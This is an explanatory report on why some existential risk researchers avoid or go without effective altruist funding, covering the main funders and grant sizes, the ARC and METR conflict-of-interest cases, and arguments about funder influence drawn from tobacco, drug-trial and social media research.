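# Why some existential risk researchers avoid effective altruist funding

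## What is EA money, and how far does existential risk research depend on it?

Existential risk studies is the study of what could cause human extinction and other global catastrophes, how likely they are, and what would make them less likely. Much of its money has come from a few wealthy donors with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can, using evidence and reasoning to decide how. Some researchers refuse this money, do not apply for it, or believe that the field's main funders have shut them out.

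Researchers in the field use two overlapping terms, and *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definitions. A global catastrophic risk is a risk that a significant fraction of humanity dies, or that well-being falls significantly across the world. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or something comparably bad, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His refined 2013 definition also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and he lists failure to reach technological maturity as one way this could happen. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) objected that this puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same class as a billion years of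 sustainable and equitable life without much new technology. The definition affects funding because a donor who accepts Bostrom's version will rank projects differently from one who mainly wants to prevent mass death.

The field is small. In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents containing either term, and found 3,437. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These counts are approximate, because they include papers that mention the risks only in passing or use "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, and omit work on pandemics or nuclear war that contains neither term. The growth looks real, though, because a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. Most of the research comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small group of authors wrote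 many of the articles.

### Why the movement's donors came to pay for it

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that a group of Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011. The paper describes the movement as combining interests in clear thinking, efficient charity and the survival of civilisation. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, ties the movement to existential risk.

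The longtermist argument rests largely on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Cremer and Kemp quote a low-end estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still come to exist if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, a research programme that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom also allows for settling other star systems and for simulated minds, which raises the estimate of future lives to as much as 10<sup>58</sup>, and almost no ordinary charity can match the expected value that results.

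This calculation depends on that first number and on giving a person who might exist in the distant future the same weight as someone alive today, which many people would not do. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, and not all of those would accept the calculation.

But a donor can decide to fund this work without accepting longtermism. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short study by the grantmaker that later became the field's largest, made the longtermist case but also argued that the work is underfunded because governments and companies have little incentive to address improbable disasters whose costs everyone would share. The study put the combined budgets of the organisations working on such risks in general at a few million dollars a year.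 The two largest, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, each spent about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy called its own inquiry "rather cursory". From the start, the funder learned what the field needed from people who worked in it, as the inquiry consisted mainly of conversations with a research associate at Bostrom's institute and the head of another institute in the field.

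Large grants began in 2015. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of influence in those years towards people from effective altruism, including Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on AI risk and was the main grantmaker in the field.

### The funders and how they decide

"EA money" means grants from donors and funds that belong to the movement or grew out of it. This includes funders that don't use the movement's name, because the label has become a poor guide to where a grant comes from.

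Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Technically, it is an adviser. A staff member investigates a proposal and submits it for conditional approval, the grants team checks the details, and Coefficient Giving then formally recommends the grant to whichever body will pay. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several of these bodies, including the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds and a public charity of its own.

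Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* reports that over 99% of recommended grants are eventually approved. The last step is therefore close to a formality, and an applicant's success depends on what happens inside Coefficient. The figure does not measure the donors' influence, however, because staff have little reason to recommend grants that a donor will not fund, and Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects in 2024. An older account by Open Philanthropy explains how far a programme officer could disagree with the leadership. At least 90% of an officer's grantmaking had to be of a kind that Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more about it. Up to 10% could go ahead without meeting that test, subject to some basic checks.

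The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no formal tie to the movement, and its only funder in 2025 was Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators each estimated, for every application, how much good each further dollar would do. Tallinn entered similar estimates of how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money, and he could adjust the final sums. Applicants don't need support from a majority of evaluators, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got about $1.6 million, nearly all of it on the recommendation of one of the three panels. This should help unusual projects, but only if an evaluator Tallinn trusts likes them.

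The Long-Term Future Fund pooled other people's donations, and was the place where an individual without connections could ask for a small grant. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of its successor. Most of its managers had other jobs in the field and judged applications part-time. They are now closing it, partly because of the limits of its host organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, for which grants to individuals or for work close to politics could carry legal or reputational risk. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager who announced the decision describes "shaping what I was willing to consider" around those limits, and applicants would have had no way of seeing that this was happening.

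The successor fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where those risks intersect with AI. Most of the old fund's remaining money will be distributed through existing applications and a new joint round, Lightcone Commons, which uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method and whose funders include both Tallinn and Moskovitz. In that round at least, donors whom applicants once approached separately will share applications and evaluators. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that another pooled fund, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing after a last round in late 2026. The FTX Future Fund was another large source for most of 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

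The Future of Life Institute is hard to classify. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, and traces its endowment to a single unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Estimates of the gift's value vary with the price of the coins. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values it at $665.8 million, while BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute sold the coins for around $500 million. But Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* shows that Open Philanthropy gave the institute $1.2 million in August 2015, and the institute's *Finances* confirms that Tallinn is one of its five directors and a past donor.

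These ties are real, but they provide little money now. The institute covered most of its 2025 spending from the endowment, and Buterin has no say in its decisions. It seems fairest to treat its current grants as outside the definition of EA money, though within reach of the same people. A researcher who objects to the movement's philosophy could take a grant from the institute without contradiction, but one who objects to research that depends on technology fortunes could not.

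### Who receives it

Four institutes come up repeatedly in arguments about this money. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom ran, closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024). Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which in late 2013 consisted of a board and one employee. Seth Baum and colleagues founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Baum was one of the two people Open Philanthropy consulted for its 2014 study. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to keep people fed after a catastrophe that ruins ordinary harvests. Cremer and Kemp, the field's best-known internal critics, worked at two of its principal institutes when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, Cremer at the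 Oxford institute and Kemp at CSER.

### How much, and what share

On 1 December 2021, Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's published grants. They found over $14 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for risks from AI. They noted that not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. Another $55 million had gone to setting up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. They offered the list as an indication of where the field's resources came from, not a full account.

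Those sums are now out of date. Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us* puts its total giving since 2014 at over $4 billion across all causes. Its published figures for recent AI work can't be compared to find a trend, because its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) counts only technical AI safety, while *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also counts security and the training of new people.

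| Funder | Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | over $1 billion | all causes; over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $157 million | technical AI safety only, up from $46 million in 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.3 million | all recommendations; about $9.7 million depends on matching gifts |
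| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $26.7 million | grants to charitable organisations, out of $46.2 million spent |

The billion-dollar figure is a poor measure of existential risk funding because Coefficient also pays for malaria prevention, housing reform and farm animal welfare. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's global health recommendations for the year to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Biosecurity is a smaller but substantial part of its funding, with more than 140 grants worth over $260 million listed on Longterm Wiki. Tallinn's giving has also grown, though unevenly. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $2 million for 2019, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024, and the fund estimated between $20 million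 and $40 million for 2026.

These sources don't show what percentage of the field's funding comes from effective altruists. The funders' pages show what they gave, but calculating the percentage also requires the field's total income, including university salaries, research council grants, government contracts and gifts from foundations with no link to the movement. Jehn and colleagues counted documents, which can't stand in for income because a salaried professor can write a paper on existential risk without a grant.

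The answer also depends heavily on how one defines the field. If it includes technical AI safety, Coefficient's $157 million in one year makes heavy dependence on EA money hard to doubt. If it means scholars who study catastrophe in general, most of that money never reaches them. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside breakdown, estimates that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 total went to AI and only about $161,000 to catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, including $30,000 for ALLFED.

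Low totals outside AI do not show independence, because a small sum can be most of a small institute's income. The Future of Humanity Institute plainly depended heavily on EA money. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had given it $14 million, nearly thirteen times the annual budget reported in 2014, although the institute also had money from Elon Musk and its costs had presumably risen since 2014. The same comparison for CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and ALLFED would require each institute's accounts, with income listed by donor and year.

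## Who avoids the money, and how good is the evidence?

Refusals of EA money are barely documented. No named existential risk researcher seems to have said clearly in public that they turned down a grant because effective altruists were paying for it. The evidence consists of a few named critics who object to the movement's influence, two AI research organisations that reportedly avoided one funder because of a conflict of interest, and a good deal of second-hand or anonymous testimony, some of it about people who would gladly take the money.

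### Five behaviours that are easy to confuse

Researchers go without EA money in at least five ways, which differ in who makes the decision and how likely others are to hear about it.

| Behaviour | Does the researcher decline money? | Likely public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an offered grant | Yes | None, unless one side discloses it |
| Never applying, on principle | Yes | None |
| Returning money | Yes, unless the law compels it | Accounts, sometimes an announcement |
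| Declining one funder because of a conflict of interest | Yes, but only that funder's | Sometimes a published policy |
| Going without because one expects rejection | No | At most a complaint |

A researcher who doesn't apply because they expect rejection would still accept a grant if offered one, so they aren't declining the money. They are hard to distinguish from someone who never applies on principle, because neither appears in any grant database and the same person can have both reasons. Someone who has attacked effective altruism's philosophy in print, for example, may object to its money and also doubt that they could get it.

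An organisation that avoids Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest could still take money from Jaan Tallinn, and its reason may have nothing to do with effective altruism. Returned money is also ambiguous evidence, because the best-known returns followed FTX's bankruptcy, when recipients had legal as well as moral reasons to return it.

Researchers probably seldom turn down a grant offer, even if many avoid the funding. Anyone with a strong objection would usually drop out before or during Coefficient Giving's investigation, which comes before any offer. This is an inference from how the process works, because the main funders do not seem to publish figures on people who withdraw.

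### Critics who still deal with the funders

Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, gave a long interview in late 2022 to Jones and Klemperer (2022), in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*. He had joined an effective altruism community in Australia in 2017, but drifted away because members became defensive when he criticised texts by Bostrom or by William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement. At the end of 2018, he said, he was "more or less forced to become re-involved". He thought it almost impossible to work on catastrophic risk without dealing with effective altruists, who were the field's primary funders and supplied its dominant way of thinking.

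Kemp objected to billionaires deciding who becomes the public face of a field. But he did not say that he refuses their money, and he describes something closer to reluctant participation than to abstention. He also told Jones and Klemperer that he uses GiveWell and that effective altruism may have done more good than harm so far.

Kemp's later work also suggests that he has no strict rule against EA money. He is one of nine co-authors on the bibliometric review by Jehn and colleagues, which Open Philanthropy supported, and he probably would not have joined the project if he had such a rule. The author statement credits only Florian Jehn with obtaining the funding, so the support does not show that Kemp was paid. Another co-author had a European Research Council grant, so the paper also drew on public money.

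Researchers who avoid effective altruist funding are hard to count because it isn't clear whether to count people, projects or institutions. A researcher could refuse every grant in their own name and still write papers with colleagues whose salaries come from Open Philanthropy, or work at an institute that depends on Jaan Tallinn's donations.

Jehn and colleagues don't mention reluctance to take EA money when they discuss the field's challenges, although their review would have been a natural place for it. They know its critics well, and cite *Democratising Risk* and several other attacks on the field's methods and lack of diversity. The challenges they discuss include the lack of journals, the dominance of AI, the shortage of women and weak links to policy. When they mention money there, they ask for more funding for regional research hubs and for researchers outside the countries that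 dominate the field.

On the day the paper came out in July 2025, Jehn posted a summary online with a much gloomier comment. He wrote that every researcher he had talked to in the past year or so who worked on global catastrophic risks other than AI was worried about the field's future. A large share of the funding had moved to AI, and ALLFED, where he works, was cutting many of its programmes. He urged Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to put more money into work on the other risks (Jehn and colleagues).

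Jehn's comment is useful evidence about why some researchers have no EA grant, although he has an obvious interest in the matter and his conversations were not a survey. The people he describes wanted EA money but could not secure enough of it, and he mentions nobody who had turned it down.

Other critics have criticized the movement's conduct under their own names. Knutsson (2019) argues that some people in effective altruist and existential risk circles act in misleading or opaque ways to gain influence. That could be a reason to avoid the movement's money, but criticism alone is poor evidence that someone refuses it, because a critic can still apply for funding, as Kemp's case suggests.

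### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align AI systems with human interests, is the most specific case of avoidance. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's grants, a commenter wrote that ARC had avoided the funder's money for a time because of a conflict of interest. A comment in a separate discussion traced the conflict to one person at each organisation.

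ARC took Open Philanthropy's money at least twice, according to the funder's grant records, which list one grant of $265,000 and another of $1.25 million. The larger was a two-year grant from November 2022 and followed support in March of that year, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The commenter had assumed that Open Philanthropy had never funded ARC. A member of the funder's staff replied that it had, and that it would do so again, depending partly on how much more money ARC could use. The commenter accepted the correction but maintained that there had been a period of avoidance.

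Both accounts can be true. ARC may have avoided Open Philanthropy's money before March 2022, or after the second grant ran out, which for a two-year grant would have been about November 2024. It may also have declined to ask for more while it was still spending what it had. Open Philanthropy lists no third grant, which is what we would expect if ARC was avoiding its money, but also if ARC had enough or the funder had made no offer.

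It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy chose not to fund ARC or ARC avoided the money. The comment that traced the conflict to two people first described Open Philanthropy as not funding ARC, and described ARC as avoiding the money only in a footnote. ARC does not seem to have given a public account, so the claim that it avoided the money depends on what outsiders say.

ARC was not rejecting EA money in general. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1,846,000 for its evaluations team, according to a reader's tally beneath *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2024). That gift was larger than the two Open Philanthropy grants combined.

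### METR and the money it does refuse

ARC's evaluations team is now METR, an independent nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. One participant in the discussions about ARC said that METR, too, tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. But another named METR among the main recipients of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants.

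METR clearly accepts some EA money. Its published list of funders includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that grew out of effective altruism, as well as grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so the omission proves little.

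METR's published funding restrictions are about AI companies. It has never accepted funding from them, although it uses substantial free access to their models. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In a fundraising post, METR's founder described an earlier, looser policy of accepting money from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*).

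METR's stated reason is independence, since it has to judge the arguments that AI companies make about the safety of their own models. This refusal is well documented, with a named organisation, a written rule and a reason, but the money METR refuses is not EA money.

The same reasoning could extend to Open Philanthropy, although METR does not say it avoids anyone's money on these grounds. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. METR evaluates both companies' models, so it might reasonably have worried about depending on a funder he helped to run, but it accepted him as an unpaid adviser.

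METR could also afford to be selective about its funders. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED and backed by the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, among others (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). This was its share of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. Very few organisations in the field have an alternative source of funding that large.

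Groups that measure AI progress differ on which funding they accept. Epoch AI, which worked with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies, including Google (Epoch AI's *Support us*).

### Why nobody knows how common refusal is

Nobody seems to know how many existential risk researchers have declined EA money or how many had a realistic chance of getting it, and no survey appears to have asked them about this. Without both numbers, one can't estimate how often researchers refuse it.

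Grant databases are little help because they list only the grants that funders made. Someone missing from them could have refused a grant, been rejected for one, or never needed one. Even a funder's own staff can be wrong about whom it has funded. In one of the discussions about ARC, an Open Philanthropy staff member shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies. It included two writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. This surprised a reader, who had the impression that Future Perfect cared about its financial independence from Open Philanthropy. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect.

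People who decline a grant may keep quiet about it because they want money from the same funder later, or because they don't want to embarrass colleagues who accepted it. Some organisations also treat funding as confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects covered by its confidentiality policy, which has six levels of secrecy. Such a policy isn't suspicious, but an organisation with one could turn down a grant without any outsider finding out.

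Anonymous testimony adds some evidence, but readers can't check whether an anonymous critic was ever offered funding, or whether several complaints come from the same person. Cremer and Kemp wrote under their own names that they had feared losing funding, but others with the same fear have an obvious reason to stay anonymous.

Claims that a person or group could not get funding need particular care. One commenter listed more than a dozen people and organisations that the commenter believed could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. The commenter later added a probable counterexample and explained that "unable to get funding" meant unable to get it for the work these people considered most important, so some of them might have received a grant for something else. Anyone who didn't apply because they believed such claims was relying on an untested prediction.

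These problems bias the record in both directions. Private refusals make avoidance look rarer than it is, while some outsiders make it look more common by assuming that every critic without funding rejected it on principle. The few documented cases give only a low minimum for the number of researchers who avoid the money.

A survey of published authors would help, but it would miss some of the most relevant people. Jehn and colleagues note that much of the field's research, especially technical work on AI, never appears in academic journals. Researchers who left because they would not take the money, or could not get it, may have published nothing on the subject since. Kemp would probably have been one of them if he had not come back in 2018, and no one would have asked him why he left.

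## What are the integrity arguments for refusing, and do they hold?

The case for refusing effective altruist money comes mainly from critics of its influence, most of whom never tell anyone to turn it down. Their objections amount to five arguments, each with two premises that must both be true for the argument to hold.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Donors pay for scholars whose ideas they already like. A field staffed by such scholars leans towards the donors' ideas. | Taking the money adds to the lean. |
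| Self-censorship | Grantees need the funder's goodwill for their next grant. People avoid criticising those whose goodwill they need. | A grantee's published views are not fully their own. |
| Stake in the findings | The funder gains or loses by what the research finds. Funders with such a stake tend to get the findings that suit them. | Research they pay for is probably biased. |
| Discounting | Outsiders trust research less when an interested party paid for it. Research on catastrophe is useful only if outsiders trust it. | Taking the money makes even sound work less useful. |
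| Tainted source | The donor made the money dishonestly or harmfully. Accepting it rewards the donor or shares in the wrong. | Taking it is wrong, however good the research. |

### Donors choose scholars whose ideas suit them

Kemp made the selection argument to Jones and Klemperer in late 2022. He said that billionaires fund the academics who best amplify the donors' ideology and interests, and he called effective altruism by and large a form of "long-range regulatory capture". Regulatory capture normally means that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Kemp meant a slower process in which donors fund thinkers, the thinkers' ideas and followers move into think tanks and government, and policies that suit the donors arrive there as expert advice. His examples were the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Centre for Long-Term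 Resilience, a British think tank that two former public servants set up with effective altruist funding.

Kemp also imagined a William MacAskill with the same background and gift for persuasion who argued for degrowth and for moratoriums on facial recognition and autonomous weapons. He thought it unquestionable that billionaires would not back this MacAskill. This is plausible, but nobody can check it, and something similar is true of almost any donor to any cause.

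The argument works only if donors favour research for reasons other than its quality, and if they supply so much of the field's income that a scholar they pass over can't easily find funding elsewhere. Kemp's own account leaves some doubt about how much influence donors have. He gave three reasons why longtermists neglect climate change, none of which depends on donors: their leading writers are moral philosophers with no scientific training, their methods treat hazards one at a time, and they expect technology to solve the problem. He also thought the movement had turned from global poverty towards longtermism partly because that suited donors such as Moskovitz, yet Moskovitz's foundation still pays for a great deal of malaria prevention.

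The usual reply is that donors may fund what they believe in, and that the recipients held their views before they were funded. Few people object when an animal welfare foundation prefers applicants who care about animals, and Bostrom was writing about existential risk more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's large grants. This seems right as a defence of individual scholars, because there is little sign that grants bought anyone's opinion.

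But the selection argument can hold even if every scholar is sincere, because it concerns which scholars get the money to stay in the field. The comparison with animal welfare is also weaker than it looks. A foundation that wants to persuade people can reasonably choose those who agree with it, but one that wants to know how likely extinction is has a reason not to choose researchers by their answer. Avoiding this is hard even in good faith, because funders have to judge quality, and a reviewer who thinks a conclusion is badly wrong will usually think the argument for it is poor as well.

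The tobacco industry's research council is an extreme case of a funder selecting which research to support without controlling the results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares tobacco and technology money, recounts that by 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that work was sound, but lawyers usually made the council's grant decisions. They refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

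Social media research is a more recent case. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Ties were common in papers about people who share misinformation and sparse in papers about the dynamics of the platforms. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that they can't show that the money caused it.

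Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of existential risk research, and the nearest evidence doesn't simply show donors steering the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares grants with research attention by topic. Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, had about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while funding for AI governance outpaced publications. According to the same analysis, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, which weakens the premise that scholars have nowhere else to go for money.

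Grant totals leave out company salaries, though, and AI companies do a lot of interpretability research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the topic's popularity to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of "associated grantmakers". (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) If Anthropic were the main reason researchers chose interpretability, refusing philanthropic grants would leave that influence in place.

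One person's refusal does not reduce the selection effect and may make it worse. If the people who refuse are mostly those who disagree with the donors, the scholars who are still funded will, as a group, agree with the donors more than before. Refusal avoids this only if the person who refuses finds other funding and continues the research.

### A community that money helps to hold together

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the social side of this in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes their method as ethnography, meaning that they observed what members of a group do and how they talk to each other. They looked at four areas: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting AI progress, AI safety research, and prize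 competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Someone might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, take career advice from the movement, get a job at an AI company, and read safety papers on the community's forums. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it. The proposed code of conduct repeats the study's warning about "epistemic monoculture" and notes how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation.

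Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team began work on the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was putting large sums into a community that was already close-knit. Some of his foundation's grants went to computer science professors, who used them to pay for a term without teaching. According to Ahmed, the professors thought of the money as "just a grant" and did not look into the ideological project behind it.

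These professors complicate the selection argument because they were outside the community, and a donor interested only in existing believers would not have funded them. The money may have drawn them in, or they may have done the research they had always wanted to do and moved on. We can't tell which from the study. It describes how a community recruits and sustains itself, but it has no comparison group and doesn't measure whether a grant changed anyone's conclusions. Most academic disciplines also have their own jargon, gatekeepers and career paths. So the study makes it plausible that funding and community strengthen each other, but it leaves open whether researchers would have reached different findings with other funding.

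Refusing a grant may accomplish less than one might think, since a researcher who turns down every grant can still learn from the effective altruist community's forums, cite its forecasts and find collaborators through its career advisers.

### Grantees censor themselves

This argument requires only that grantees expect a penalty from funders and change what they write because of it, even if no funder punishes anyone. Cremer and Kemp feared they might have to do this over one paper.

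In other settings, people do adjust in advance. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large staff of policy, communications and legal people vetted papers before publication, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". But OpenAI could forbid publication, which a grantmaker normally can't do. Tobacco funding is a closer parallel, and a single withdrawal of support could make a whole faculty cautious for years. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual support from a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students had helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

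Silence is much harder to interpret. Abdalla and Abdalla also mention Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research institute that gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about the ethical problems its funders cause. They think the risk of losing that money must have some effect, but admit it may not be the reason for the silence.

However, grantees often criticise effective altruists in public. Jehn, for example, publicly asked Open Philanthropy, which had supported his review, for more funding for his subject. This is good evidence that some grantees feel free to speak, at least about priorities. It is weaker evidence that they feel free to make more personal or fundamental criticisms, and a request like Jehn's is a rather safe form of dissent.

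Refusing funding works better against self-censorship than against selection. Someone who has given up on ever getting a grant has one less reason to be careful about what they say. But they may still have to be careful if their employer, co-authors or journal referees depend on the same funder, and people who want to keep the option of applying later will stay careful too. Refusing also doesn't help colleagues who took the money. A secure university salary would probably do more to help a researcher speak candidly than refusing funding without one.

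### The funder has a stake in the findings

Medicine has the best measurements of what sponsors do to research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, the second ratio would mean that about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions, and the data on harms were too sparse to show whether sponsored studies differed.

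The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

A comparison like this can mislead if companies test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials that disappointed the sponsor were less likely to be published. The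 gap also shrank after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

The gaps can be much larger where researchers have more freedom over questions and methods. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 63 that the meat industry funded, 75% reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 10% of the independently funded studies. Only three of the 63 included a declaration that the sponsor had played an active part in the design or analysis. These studies did not all address the same question, so some of the difference presumably reflects which projects the industry chose to pay for.

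The available figures on AI researchers' exposure to company money are weak evidence about its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 58% of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto who had published on AI ethics, and whose funding could be established, had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The share was the same for AI professors in general, so the companies do not appear to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, but they think money can bias research without any such intention. They acknowledge that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, partly because the harms of technology are harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer.

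None of these percentages applies to Coefficient Giving or Tallinn. A drug company's income from a product depends on what the trials find, and everyone knows in advance which result it wants. A philanthropist who funds research on existential risk has nothing to sell. If good research showed that engineered pandemics were much less likely than people had feared, the philanthropist could spend the money on something else, and so would have good reason to want to know.

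Philanthropists do have other attachments. A donor who has said publicly that AI may cause extinction would find it awkward to learn otherwise, and programme staff whose careers depend on a risk might be slow to accept that it is small. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for medical trial protocols, warns that trials with non-industry funders, such as private foundations, are also susceptible to bias.

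I would expect such a bias to be weaker than a drug company's, but also much harder to detect.

Unlike medicine, existential risk research has few independently funded studies of the same questions to compare. Researchers also can't check their estimates against an observed rate of human extinction, whereas drug trials have outcomes that anyone can count.

The argument is much stronger when donors' wealth depends on AI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the movement's forum, describes how effective altruists went to work at AI companies, became rich as the companies' value rose, and now give to organisations in the movement, including some that evaluate those companies. Personal ties add to the problem. Transformer notes that Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Commenters who said that ARC avoided the funder's money may have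 had this sort of conflict in mind.

Even here, it isn't obvious which findings the donors would prefer. A shareholder in an AI company might welcome research that finds its models safe. But Transformer also describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then present their own firm as the responsible one to build the technology. Research that finds AI powerful and dangerous would suit them.

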